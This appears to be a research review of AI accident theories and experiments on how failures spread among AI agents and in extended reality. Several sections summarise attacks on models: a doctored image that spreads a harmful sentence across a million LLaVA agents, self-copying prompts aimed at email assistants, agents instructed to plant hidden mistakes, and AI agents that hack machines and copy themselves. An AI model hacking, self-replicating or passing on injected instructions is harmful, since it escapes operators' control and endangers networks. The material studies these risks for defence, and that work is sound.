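Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others replied by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. Their cases included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grid management. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, they wanted to explain how groups cope when they cannot learn by trial and error because the first error may leave no chance to try again.

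*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises the researchers' findings. These organisations study near misses and treat a long quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough for flaws. They keep people with varied expertise, so that someone may question the usual explanation of an odd reading. A small group always watches the whole operation, teams practise improvising, and anyone can stop the work. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing. The researchers' answer to Perrow's dilemma is that shared training and goals provide central direction while people on the spot make the decisions.

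Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI in a high-risk setting where the surrounding organisation cannot become highly reliable. His example is face recognition. In 15 deployments at public events, the South Wales Police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. A police force could cope with that error rate if staff checked every alarm before acting, but an officer whose body camera ran the same software with the same accuracy would have no time to catch its errors when facing a person believed to be armed.

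It is hard to tell which organisations are highly reliable. Roberts proposed counting the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count reaches tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that most hazardous operations could fail at any second, so an organisation with deaths every day might still pass this test. They prefer to use accident rates for a given activity, and by that measure landing on aircraft carriers is fairly dangerous.

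### An attempt to reconcile the two theories

Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia argued in 2009 that both sides had neglected time. In their account, as Williams and Yampolskiy explain it, an organisation starts with sound procedures and well-trained staff, and for a while it behaves as high-reliability theory describes. Its good safety record then makes people complacent, and they gradually depart from the written procedures to save effort, a process known as "practical drift". The parts of the organisation no longer work closely together. When an emergency suddenly requires them to, the staff cannot manage the complexity, and a normal accident follows.

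This kind of drift is easy to imagine with AI. Hospital staff might check every AI-written prescription in the first month and one in fifty by the third year. The software would be no worse, but the hospital would have lost a safeguard without anyone deciding to remove it.

Perrow rejected the reconciliation. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a reply by Shrivastava and his co-authors, reports his view that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has been running, and that normal accidents are inevitable even in organisations that follow high-reliability practices. Another weakness of the reconciliation is that, after any accident, defenders of high-reliability theory can say the organisation had already stopped being highly reliable, so no accident could prove them wrong.

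### Systems safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that both schools misunderstood the systems they studied. Perrow classed whole industries, including nuclear weapons and aircraft, as complex and tightly coupled. Leveson and colleagues point out that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and that commercial aircraft have a very low accident rate. They add that mining and oil refining, which Perrow placed in safer categories, have poor safety records. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some systems' coupling from how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

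Leveson and colleagues make a similar criticism of high-reliability theory. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handovers, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters. On this view, coupling is largely a design choice, and a hazardous industry does not make accidents inevitable. Designers can remove a dangerous material, simplify a mechanism or separate two parts, and each change can improve safety without adding the complexity that worried Perrow.

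Leveson also distinguishes reliability from safety. As engineers expected, the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during its 1999 descent. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed although the legs, software and engines had all worked as specified. According to the trade magazine Control, Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of controlling how parts interact, and regards the traditional reliance on backups as inadequate.

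*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to AI. A model's score on a test of accuracy, bias or alignment describes one component, so it cannot establish that a hospital or factory using the model is safe. The paper cites an American healthcare model that used patients' past costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and could have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

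### Rating an AI system

Williams and Yampolskiy turn these theories into a set of ratings that an organisation can apply before anything goes wrong. An analyst first chooses a "target", something the AI's output can affect, and then rates the connection between the AI and that target. Four ratings concern whether people could step in: time delay, observability, human attention and correctability. The other four are coupling, complexity of interaction, energy level and knowledge gap.

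Suppose an electricity company uses one AI model in two ways. As an adviser, it recommends which power lines to switch on or off, and an operator decides. As a controller, it switches the lines itself. Williams and Yampolskiy do not rate a power grid, so the values below are illustrative.

| Rating | What it measures | Adviser | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time delay | Time between the AI's output and a significant effect | Minutes | Seconds |
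| Observability (0–5) | How well people can see the system's internal state | 2 | 2 |
| Human attention | Hours a day that operators spend monitoring the AI when nothing seems wrong | 6 | 1 |
| Correctability (0–5) | How easily operators can deal with a failure | 5 | 2 |
| Coupling | Number and strength of the AI's connections to other parts | Medium | High |
| Complexity of interaction | How difficult it is to foresee what those connections will do | Moderate | Complex |
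| Energy level | Energy that the system produces or has available | High | High |
| Knowledge gap | How far use of the technology has outrun understanding of it | Medium | Medium |

Five of the eight ratings change, although the model is the same. The controller acts before an operator has time to object, and people watch it less because its purpose is to save them work. Operators can ignore the adviser if it fails, but someone has to take over the switching at once if the controller does. The controller also forms a tighter loop with the grid, since each line it switches changes the power flows it measures next.

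Williams and Yampolskiy then combine the ratings for coupling and complexity into a "system accident risk", which is medium for the adviser and catastrophic, the highest level, for the controller. They combine energy level and knowledge gap to determine the potential damage and who would suffer it. For both uses, the potential damage is high and extends to bystanders.

They also recommend safeguards based on the ratings. The controller should have a separate monitoring system because its delay is short and its observability is poor. Because its correctability is low, it should also have a backup that does not use AI, unless the company can take the controller offline. They recommend an ethics committee for both uses because bystanders could be harmed.

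The results depend heavily on the analyst's judgement. If the analyst rates the controller's interactions as moderately complex, its accident risk falls from catastrophic to high. If the analyst rates its knowledge gap as high, because no company has yet run a grid this way, its potential damage becomes catastrophic and extends to future generations. That category hardly makes sense for a blackout, though it does for radioactive waste.

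An adviser becomes more like a controller if operators approve its advice as a formality, because the advice then takes effect with less delay and less human attention. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that automation makes operators less attentive and less able to take back control, so correctability may fall too. A company would need to repeat the rating every year or so, based on what operators actually do.

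The ratings omit the controller's possible benefits. For example, it could disconnect an overloaded line and stop a cascade when a person would have been too slow. Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that loosely coupled systems can be less robust, but their scales measure only the dangers of tight coupling.

### Tail risks without a faulty component

Kolt and colleagues extend the idea of accidents without a broken part beyond individual machines and organisations. They argue that tail risks can arise from the way AI systems interact with markets, companies and institutions, as well as from a defect that spreads out of one system. For example, commercial incentives may lead companies to use AI in high-stakes work without adequate safeguards, and rapid adoption then increases the number of places where something could go wrong. An investigator who examined each system separately might find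 nothing that explained the disaster.

Feedback loops are one way this could happen. Kolt and colleagues describe algorithms that estimate house prices. Buyers and sellers take the estimates into account, which changes sale prices, and those prices influence the next estimates. Prices could drift a long way even if each estimate followed correctly from the data. A similar loop can form when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote, because errors and biases may build up from one generation to the next.

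Kolt and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes act before the evidence is complete. They argue that the burden of early precautions often grows steadily, while the harm from delay can multiply as a failure spreads. They also criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk by effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", because a complex system's worst effects may not occur or become foreseeable until it is too late.

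Kroll and colleagues think disasters are more foreseeable than Kolt and colleagues suggest. They argue that people usually knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Challenger, Bhopal and Fukushima, but that organisations failed to act because of their structure, politics or finances. On this view, companies and regulators should focus on getting warnings to people with the power to respond, whereas on Kolt and colleagues' view it is more important to limit the damage from failures that nobody predicted. The two views are compatible, since people can know that a seal is weak without foreseeing everything that will follow when it breaks.

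Without measurements of such failures, the argument about tail risks shows that these disasters are possible but not how likely or large they are. It is also hard to test, because almost any accident with an unclear cause could seem to fit it unless investigators can show that each component met its specification, as they did for the Mars Polar Lander.

### Occurrence or magnitude

Normal accident theory mainly concerns whether accidents happen. Leveson and colleagues note that Perrow's classification by complexity and coupling "considers only likelihood" and ignores the possible losses. A bakery may have processes as complicated as a chemical plant's, but it has no toxic gas to release.

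The theory makes a limited prediction about size. Perrow called a failure an "incident" if the damage stayed within one part or unit, and an "accident" if it spread further and disrupted the system's output. Tight coupling makes an incident more likely to become an accident. But a factory that stops for a week and a reactor that contaminates a region are both accidents by this definition. Perrow explained the difference with a separate idea, catastrophic potential. In *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (2011), he linked it to concentrations of people, economic power and hazardous materials.

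The history of nuclear power suggests that the theory is a poor guide to the largest disasters. The accident at Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, badly damaged the plant but only came close to releasing a disastrous amount of radiation. Chernobyl and Fukushima were far worse. Perrow linked Fukushima to normal accidents in 2011, but later wrote in *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, an essay in The Montreal Review, that neither disaster was a normal accident.

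High-reliability theory has a similar limitation because it judges organisations by how rarely they fail. Its researchers used power-grid management as one of their model cases, yet blackouts hit large areas of the northeastern United States in 1965 and 2003 (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018). A grid can work well almost every day for decades and still fail on a very large scale.

Williams and Yampolskiy try to cover both questions but do not keep them fully apart. They describe the combination of coupling and complexity in one place as the risk of an accident and in another as its severity. The difference matters in one of their own examples, Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that produced hate speech after users manipulated it. They give Tay the highest rating for system accident risk, because social networks are complex and tightly coupled, but a low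 rating for potential damage, because the most that could be lost was Microsoft's reputation.

Williams and Yampolskiy estimate maximum damage separately, by imagining what a hostile person could do with control of the AI's output. The adviser and the controller would differ most in this estimate, because someone who took over the controller could switch off the lines directly, while someone who took over the adviser would still have to get bad recommendations past the operators. Williams and Yampolskiy treat the estimate as an upper limit that accidents will rarely approach, since only eight of the 92 AI incidents they reviewed involved malicious intent.

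Even this upper limit is uncertain. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that the maximum damage from a failed cooling component in a nuclear plant could be a lost day of work, a ruined reactor or harm to millions of people, depending on how many backups the analyst assumes will also fail. They estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner could do a few hundred dollars' worth of damage, then learned that one had become tangled in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor and that paramedics had to free her.

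Systems safety helps more with limiting the size of a disaster than with predicting it. Dulac and colleagues observe that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way the ship might sink. The equivalent for the grid controller could be a limit on how many lines it may switch in an hour, or a manual control room that staff use regularly. Either could make a disaster smaller, whatever its cause.

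Leveson and colleagues insist on comparing systems with similar hazards, which also suggests how to make a fair test. Comparing a chatbot with a reactor's control software would reveal little about coupling, because a reactor failure can do so much more harm. A better experiment would use the same model on the same simulated grid, introduce the same errors, and change only whether an operator has to approve each action. If the theories are right about coupling, the errors should spread further when the model acts without approval.

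## Experiments with connected AI agents

Since 2024, researchers have tested how failures spread among AI agents built from language models. Some introduce a mistake or a malicious instruction into a group of connected agents and measure how many agents it affects or how much worse the group performs. Others study the mistakes that agents make without such interference. The experiments are small or artificial, but they replace some of the cascade models' assumptions with measurements.

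### Early work on spread among agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated by far the largest groups, with up to a million agents. Most of the agents ran LLaVA-1.5, a small model that handles images and text, and each agent had an album of recent images. In every round, the simulation paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair showed the other an image and asked a question. The researchers put a doctored image into the album of one or more agents. This image made an agent produce a harmful sentence chosen in advance, and it spread from album to album as the agents talked.

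In groups of 256 agents where only one album contained the image at the start, more than 90% of the agents had produced the harmful sentence by about round 17, and nearly all had by round 24. An attacker who reached the agents separately, one per round, would have affected only 32 after 32 rounds.

In the million-agent simulation, the image affected almost every agent before round 32. The paper's title and summary suggest that the outbreak began with one agent, but the researchers put the image into 1,024 albums to save computing time. Their formula implies that starting with one agent would have taken about 14 more rounds under ideal conditions, so the shortcut makes little difference to the conclusion.

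The formula is a standard epidemic model. β (beta) is the chance that an affected agent passes the image on when it asks a question, and γ (gamma) is the chance that it recovers in a given round, for example because newer images push the doctored one out of its album. An agent asks the question in only half of its conversations, so early in the outbreak an affected agent passes the image on an average of β/2 times per round. It stays affected for an average of 1/γ rounds, so it affects an average of β/(2γ) others, which corresponds to λ in the branching process. The outbreak dies out if this number is 1 or less; otherwise, the affected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β. The table shows the results when every attempt to pass the image on succeeds (β = 1).

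| Chance of recovery per round | Others affected by each agent early on | Share of agents affected in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 90% |
| 10% | 5 | 80% |
| 25% | 2 | 50% |
| 40% | 1.25 | 20% |
| 50% | 1 | 0% |

Recovery has to be fast to stop the spread by itself, but it can be slower when combined with other measures. If a filter blocked 80% of transmissions, a recovery rate of 10% per round would be enough. Gu and colleagues did not find a practical defence that meets the threshold. When they cut the albums from ten images to two, so that agents lost the doctored image sooner, the share of agents producing the harmful sentence at round 16 fell from 78% to 54% in one version of the test, but the outbreak still reached 90% of agents, about five rounds later than before.

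The image still affected nearly all the agents when half of them ran a different model. However, the researchers had designed it to work on both models, so the result applies to a well-prepared attacker. An accidental fault in one model might not spread to the other. Random pairing also helps the image spread, because any agent can soon reach any other. That would be unusual in a company's network.

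Other early work studied self-copying prompts, which are instructions that an AI system repeats in its output so that they reach the next system. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cohen and others that aimed such prompts at AI e-mail assistants. In both kinds of experiment, the malicious content stayed the same as it spread, so a defender who learned to recognise it might have been able to block it everywhere.

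### One faulty agent in a team

Errors can also come from a single unreliable agent. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems of two to five agents. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made inconspicuous mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which are now old models, and worked on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and evaluating texts.

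Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell by 10.5% in flat systems, where all the agents exchange messages as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where a higher-level agent oversees others that also talk among themselves. Performance also fell more in programming (22.6%) than in translation (4.7%), presumably because one wrong line can stop a whole program from working, while a translation with one clumsy phrase is still usable.

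The hierarchy may do better partly because it duplicates work. Huang and colleagues explain that the higher-level agent sees several versions of an answer from agents doing the same job, so it can reject a bad one. In one of the linear systems, a single agent writes the code and another tests it, so there is no second version to use instead. The six systems also differed in their prompts and roles, and there were only two of each type, so the percentages do not measure the effect of the links alone.

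The researchers told each agent to challenge the messages it received and added an "inspector" agent to review and correct them. Together, these measures recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two more vulnerable systems where the researchers tried them.

A more capable model could do more damage as the faulty agent. Rewriting an agent's instructions to make it introduce hidden mistakes reduced performance by 18.2% with GPT-4o but only 11.4% with GPT-3.5, because GPT-4o was better at following those instructions. Better models may therefore make fewer accidental errors but do more harm when compromised.

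### Independent and coordinated teams

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by giving every arrangement the same prompts, tools and computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. The main comparison used up to four agents, and a smaller test used up to nine. The agents made their errors without the researchers planting any faults.

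The study's best-known finding is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. The next table shows these figures beside the success rates. The relative failure rates are calculated from the average success rates.

| Arrangement | Links | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to one agent | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
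| Single agent | None | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Every agent exchanges messages with every other | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | A coordinator exchanges messages with each agent | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

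The independent teams did not fail 17 times as often as a single agent. A single agent failed at 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have a failure rate only 1.87 times as high. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives an upper limit for agents that work on separate subtasks and make errors independently: a team of *n* agents is at most *n* times as likely to fail as a single agent. For the largest team tested, which had nine agents, the limit would be nine times, also below 17.

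Kim, Gu and colleagues define the figure of 17.2 as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, which they estimated from records of the agents' output. They put the rise in the failure rate itself at about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The amplification measured by the larger figure does not predict success well. Decentralised teams had the second-highest amplification but completed the most tasks, and amplification had no significant effect by itself once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

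In this experiment, adding links between agents reduced errors when the links were used to check the agents' work. Teams with a coordinator or a round of debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Independent agents exchange no messages, so their errors cannot spread from one agent to another, but those errors go straight into the final answer because nothing checks them.

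Links between agents also created new ways to fail. Misunderstood messages and conflicts over who should do what caused an error rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated pattern of links. Checking also took work, with centralised teams averaging 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

Coordination helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at the same time. But these teams scored 50.3% lower than a single agent on the Minecraft tasks, where each step depended on the one before. A company that added a coordinator to a step-by-step process might therefore get more failures.

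### When different models make the same mistake

When one AI model checks another, many developers hope to avoid shared flaws by using models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both answered a question incorrectly.

In a test of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but accurate models also shared many errors even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same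 answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Using one model to check another catches fewer errors when both tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gets 100 out of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, and an operator accepts its answer whenever a second model agrees. If the second model errs 10% of the time, independently of the first, and picks its wrong answers at random, it will miss about 10 of those 100 questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 3, which the operator will accept. If the models instead give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the operator will accept about 6. If the same questions also tend to be hard for both models, so that the second misses 40 of the 100, the number rises to 24. The check still catches most errors, but it misses many more than the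 3 the operator expected.

The same problem affects a supervising agent that judges the work of others. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger when the judge and the model it rated came from the same company.

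Larger groups of models do not necessarily solve the problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in the study got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers, but all 37 models chose the same one on one question, and 36 of them did on six others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

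A vote can also do worse than the best model because weaker models take part. But if 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made errors independently, their majority would be right on about 98% of questions with two options. Much of this benefit disappears when models make the same errors.

Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong for giving the correct one, which would make them look especially alike. Shared errors on exam questions also do not prove that agents will make the same mistakes when they operate software or machinery. Two suppliers whose models share many factual errors can still have computers that fail at different times, so a second supplier may be a good fallback during an outage even if it is a poor one for a wrong answer.

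The AI controllers at the hundred waterworks can therefore still behave very similarly, even if no two sites buy the same model. A misleading sensor reading could lead many of them to make the same wrong decision, which would be a common-cause failure.

### Programs that copy themselves between machines

The experiments so far measured text and test scores. But Guan and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and other institutions, measured how far an AI program could spread by taking control of computers. Earlier computer worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, relied on a fixed set of software flaws, so repairing those flaws stopped them. Their program used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to choose a different approach for each machine.

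The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices, with several versions of Linux and Windows. They started the program on one attacking machine and let it run without human help for seven days, and they repeated the test 15 times. These are the averages per run:

| Stage | Machines out of 33 |
|---|---|
| The program correctly identified a weakness | 31.3 |
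| It took full control | 23.1 |
| It started a working copy of itself | 20.4 |

The copies made further copies, for an average of 5.1 generations and a maximum of seven. Only 44% of the program's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. But when one copy failed, others tried the same machine again, so the program still took control of 70% of the network.

The Toronto program spread across all the main types of operating system, which weakens the argument that variety protects a network. A mix of systems normally limits a worm because a flaw in one may not exist in another. The program also used published information to attack machines through flaws that became public after its model's training had ended, and it took over the machine in 41 of 67 attempts. It ran on a local copy of the model, so no AI company could have stopped it by closing an account.

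The network was very favourable to the program. Every machine had at least one weakness that the researchers had planted, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or anyone watching for intruders. The main test also ran the model on a shared pool of processors, which may have made the program spread faster. In a separate test, the program set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). However, the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped the program hide, and the model was small enough to run on one graphics processor.

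The copies also spread more slowly than the doctored image in *Agent Smith*. Their number grew at a roughly steady rate before levelling off, while the image spread exponentially. Passing an image along in a conversation takes one step, but taking over a computer takes many, and each can fail.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an AI agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and start a working copy of an open-weight model there. Success rates varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4 and none for GPT-5, both from the previous generation. Among open-weight models copying themselves, the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%.

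Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were installing copies of Qwen, so the next generation would presumably succeed at Qwen's lower rate. If each copy had a 33% chance against each new machine and tried only one, it would produce a third of a copy on average, and the chain would soon end. With three machines to try, the average would be about one, the critical value above which a branching process can keep growing. The number of vulnerable machines within reach can therefore matter as much as the model's skill.

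### Plans for attacks on power and water systems

In October 2026, the security company Frenos published a test of whether AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos tested ten models with 2,520 requests for a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered among the most advanced succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best open-weight model from outside the United States succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2%.

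The models received information about possible targets and worked out the steps towards a given objective. A successful plan might still not cause a blackout, because operators might notice the attack, a safety device might stop it, or the equipment might behave differently from the description. The test therefore gives evidence of how many models could help an attacker to begin, but does not show how far the damage would spread. Frenos sells security services, and its results are hard to check because it did not name the models. Its researchers used a fairly simple setup and think better tools could have raised the scores.

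Sabin adds that industrial equipment can be sensitive to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack could disrupt it. Failed attempts in the Toronto network only delayed the program, but thousands of them at a waterworks could be hazardous.

### Defenders, repair and separation

Live networks have people who watch for problems, disconnect affected machines and restore them. In the epidemic formula, a higher recovery rate can turn an outbreak that reaches most agents into one that dies out, so leaving these people out of an experiment can greatly change the result. The Toronto program made an average of 20.4 copies in seven days, or about one every eight hours. A team that found and permanently repaired machines faster than that might have contained it, although the early spread was quicker than the average. A team that only restarted the machines would have left them vulnerable to the next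 attempt.

How quickly defenders would notice is unknown. The program's many failed attempts might have set off alarms, but a real attacker would try to hide them. Guan and colleagues suggest that defenders could also use AI to find and repair weaknesses.

Separation is the least tested protection. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into isolated parts, which should reduce how many machines each copy can reach, but they did not measure how much this would help. The independent teams in the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues were separate in a different sense, and they performed worse because they could not check one another. A useful design might keep the links agents use to check one another while limiting what any agent can change or install on another's machine.

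None of the experiments measured magnitude in deaths, money or duration. Losing control of twenty computers could be a nuisance in an office or a disaster in a hospital. The experiments also did not vary authority by requiring a person to approve some agents' actions and not others'. Researchers could test separation and repair by running the Toronto program again on a network divided into zones, with defenders who respond after an hour, a day or a week. The response time at which the outbreak stops growing would be more useful to a network operator than the share of undefended machines that the program can capture.

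## Experiments on perception and movement in extended reality

In the experiments with AI agents, faults passed between programs or computers, but in extended reality (XR) a fault can pass from a program to a person's body. Someone reading a false warning on a laptop can look up and check it, while a headset wearer may have to take the device off first and may already be walking.

How much wearers depend on a device's software varies with its design. A VR headset hides the room completely, but the Meta Quest 3 and Apple Vision Pro can show it using "video see-through". *Through Human Eyes and Machine Eyes* (Xiu, 2026) explains that cameras film the surroundings and screens inside the headset show the video with virtual objects added. The wearer therefore depends on the headset even to see a real staircase. AI glasses without a display provide only sound, so their wearers can compare what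 they hear with what they see.

A headset cannot physically move its wearer, but it supplies the view the wearer relies on to decide each step. Several experiments have tested what happens when that view is wrong.

### From camera to footstep

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evil Vizier*, reviewed more than 95 papers on XR systems that use language models and described the design that most of them share. An error can enter at any stage:

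1. **Sensors.** Cameras, microphones and motion sensors record the wearer and the surroundings. Darkness or noise can spoil the recording, and so can deliberate interference. *False Reality* (2025) maps how false physical signals could deceive a VR system's sensors and lead the wearer to make a wrong movement.
2. **Processing on the device.** Software turns speech into text, identifies objects and estimates where they are. If it labels a glass door as an open one, every later stage inherits the mistake.
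3. **The model.** A language model, often on a remote server, receives the text and perhaps an image, and produces an answer. It may misread the scene, or follow an instruction that someone has written on an object in it.
4. **Overlay or voice.** The device draws the answer over the wearer's view or speaks it. A correct answer can still come too late or appear over the wrong object.
5. **The wearer.** People may misunderstand the answer, hesitate, or become so absorbed in it that they miss a real hazard.

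Some systems call the model only when the wearer asks a question, while others run it in the background and offer guidance unprompted. Background systems use the model more often, so it has more chances to be wrong, but they could also warn of a hazard the wearer hadn't thought to ask about.

Researchers have mostly tested the AI and people's reactions separately. The experiments on people used no AI model, and the researchers chose which false things to show. The demonstrations with AI recorded what a device displayed or said, but not what a group of wearers then did.

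### Steering players across a room

In *Immersive Virtual Reality Attacks and the Human Joystick*, Casey, Baggili and Yarramreddy (2019) tested whether they could move VR players to a chosen spot without the players' knowledge. The 64 participants knew only that they would be playing VR games, and each played one of five games in a room 3.4 metres square. Everyone first played normally for at least one game, so the researchers could check that players did not wander to the spot by themselves. The researchers then moved the virtual scene, too slowly to notice, towards a target 1.9 metres away. They had switched off the headset's safety boundary, a virtual wall that appears when a player comes close to a real one.

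Of the 64 players, 56 (88%) walked to the target and reported noticing nothing unusual. Two players noticed, and one of them still reached the target. The result depended heavily on the game. In four of the games, players had a reason to stay near the middle of the scene, and 51 of 54 reached the target without noticing. In the fifth, they could play from anywhere, and only 5 of 10 reached the target without noticing, because some let the scene drift away from them.

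The researchers stopped anyone who came too close to a wall. The same short walk could kill someone at the top of a staircase. The experiment shows how reliably a display fault can move a person, but how badly they are hurt depends on what is in the room. The researchers also assumed that an attacker already controlled the player's computer, so the 88% does not measure how often such an attack would happen.

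### False signals over a real scene

People using AR can still see the real world, which might protect them. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks in Mixed Reality*. They use "mixed reality" for any display that places virtual content in a real setting. They asked 21 people to sit at a computer wearing a video see-through headset and click as soon as a red box on the monitor turned green. In some trials, the headset overlaid a virtual box that was partly transparent and slightly out of line with the real one, so the real box remained visible.

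In the table, a click counts as slow if it fell outside the group's normal range, which the researchers measured in an earlier round with the headset on and no virtual content.

| Virtual box | Real box at that moment | Clicked too early | Slow, among valid clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Still red | 15 of 21 | 5 of 6 |
| Red | Still red | 6 of 21 | 13 of 15 |
| Red | Just turned green | Not applicable | 16 of 21 |
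| Green | Just turned green | Not applicable | 14 of 21 |
| None, same round | Normal sequence | 0 of 84 | 33 of 84 |
| None, earlier round | Normal sequence | 0 of 168 | 10 of 168 |

Most people obeyed the false green signal even though they could see the real red one behind it. Even a virtual box of the correct colour slowed two thirds of them, so an overlay can apparently do harm just by appearing suddenly, whatever it shows. People also slowed down on trials with no virtual box, and some said in interviews that filtering out the false content took effort. A driver affected in this way would react late to a real traffic light because of a false one several junctions earlier.

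In another test, 21 participants counted red playing cards that floated in front of them while a real monitor behind the cards displayed an instruction to raise a hand. The instruction grew larger and finally flashed. Thirteen participants responded only after the cards had gone. Sixteen people had been told beforehand to stay aware of their surroundings, and ten of them still missed the instruction.

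Sound also had an effect. In a memory test, 12 people failed the fourth level when the headset played distracting sounds, compared with 2 in the round without them. Seven of the 20 people whose interviews survived at first mistook virtual sounds, such as a ringing phone, for real ones. This result is the most relevant to today's AI glasses, since most can only output sound.

Cheng and colleagues caution that they do not claim to have shown cause and effect or a result that holds for people in general. Their volunteers were mostly young and technically educated, and everyone encountered the false signals in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the later results. But the virtual boxes were crude, and a more convincing overlay might mislead more people.

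### Whether people notice

The simplest fallback for a wearer who realises that something is wrong is to stop walking or take the headset off. In *Inception Attacks*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how many people would realise. Their 27 participants, some of whom used VR daily, first used a Meta Quest headset normally. Partway through, the researchers moved them into an imitation of the headset's home screen and apps, where an attacker could read or change anything. Participants filled in a form with their institutional ID both before and after the switch.

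One of the 27 people voiced suspicion during the session. After the researchers explained what they had done, 14 people, including that person, recalled small differences, such as the size of the cursor. The other 13 had noticed nothing. Because the group was so small, the true share of users who would become suspicious could plausibly be as high as 19%, but most would still be deceived.

Nearly everyone who had seen a difference took it for an ordinary glitch, as did 14 of the 20 people whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed about the virtual boxes and sounds. Users of unreliable devices learn to ignore small faults, which makes a serious fault harder to recognise at first. These users resemble the confused operators in Perrow's account of accidents, except that they are customers with no training and no colleague watching.

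A second experiment suggests that knowing the speaker and being able to ask questions may help people detect deception. Twelve people talked in VR with a researcher's avatar, and for the last two questions the attacker replaced the researcher's live voice with a recording. Only two became suspicious, both from the group of four who spoke to that researcher every day. One of them had asked for a question to be clarified and received no reply. Experience with VR did not help participants notice the deception. Yang and colleagues expect that attackers will soon be able to use AI-generated speech to answer such questions in the right voice.

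### Scenarios too dangerous to test

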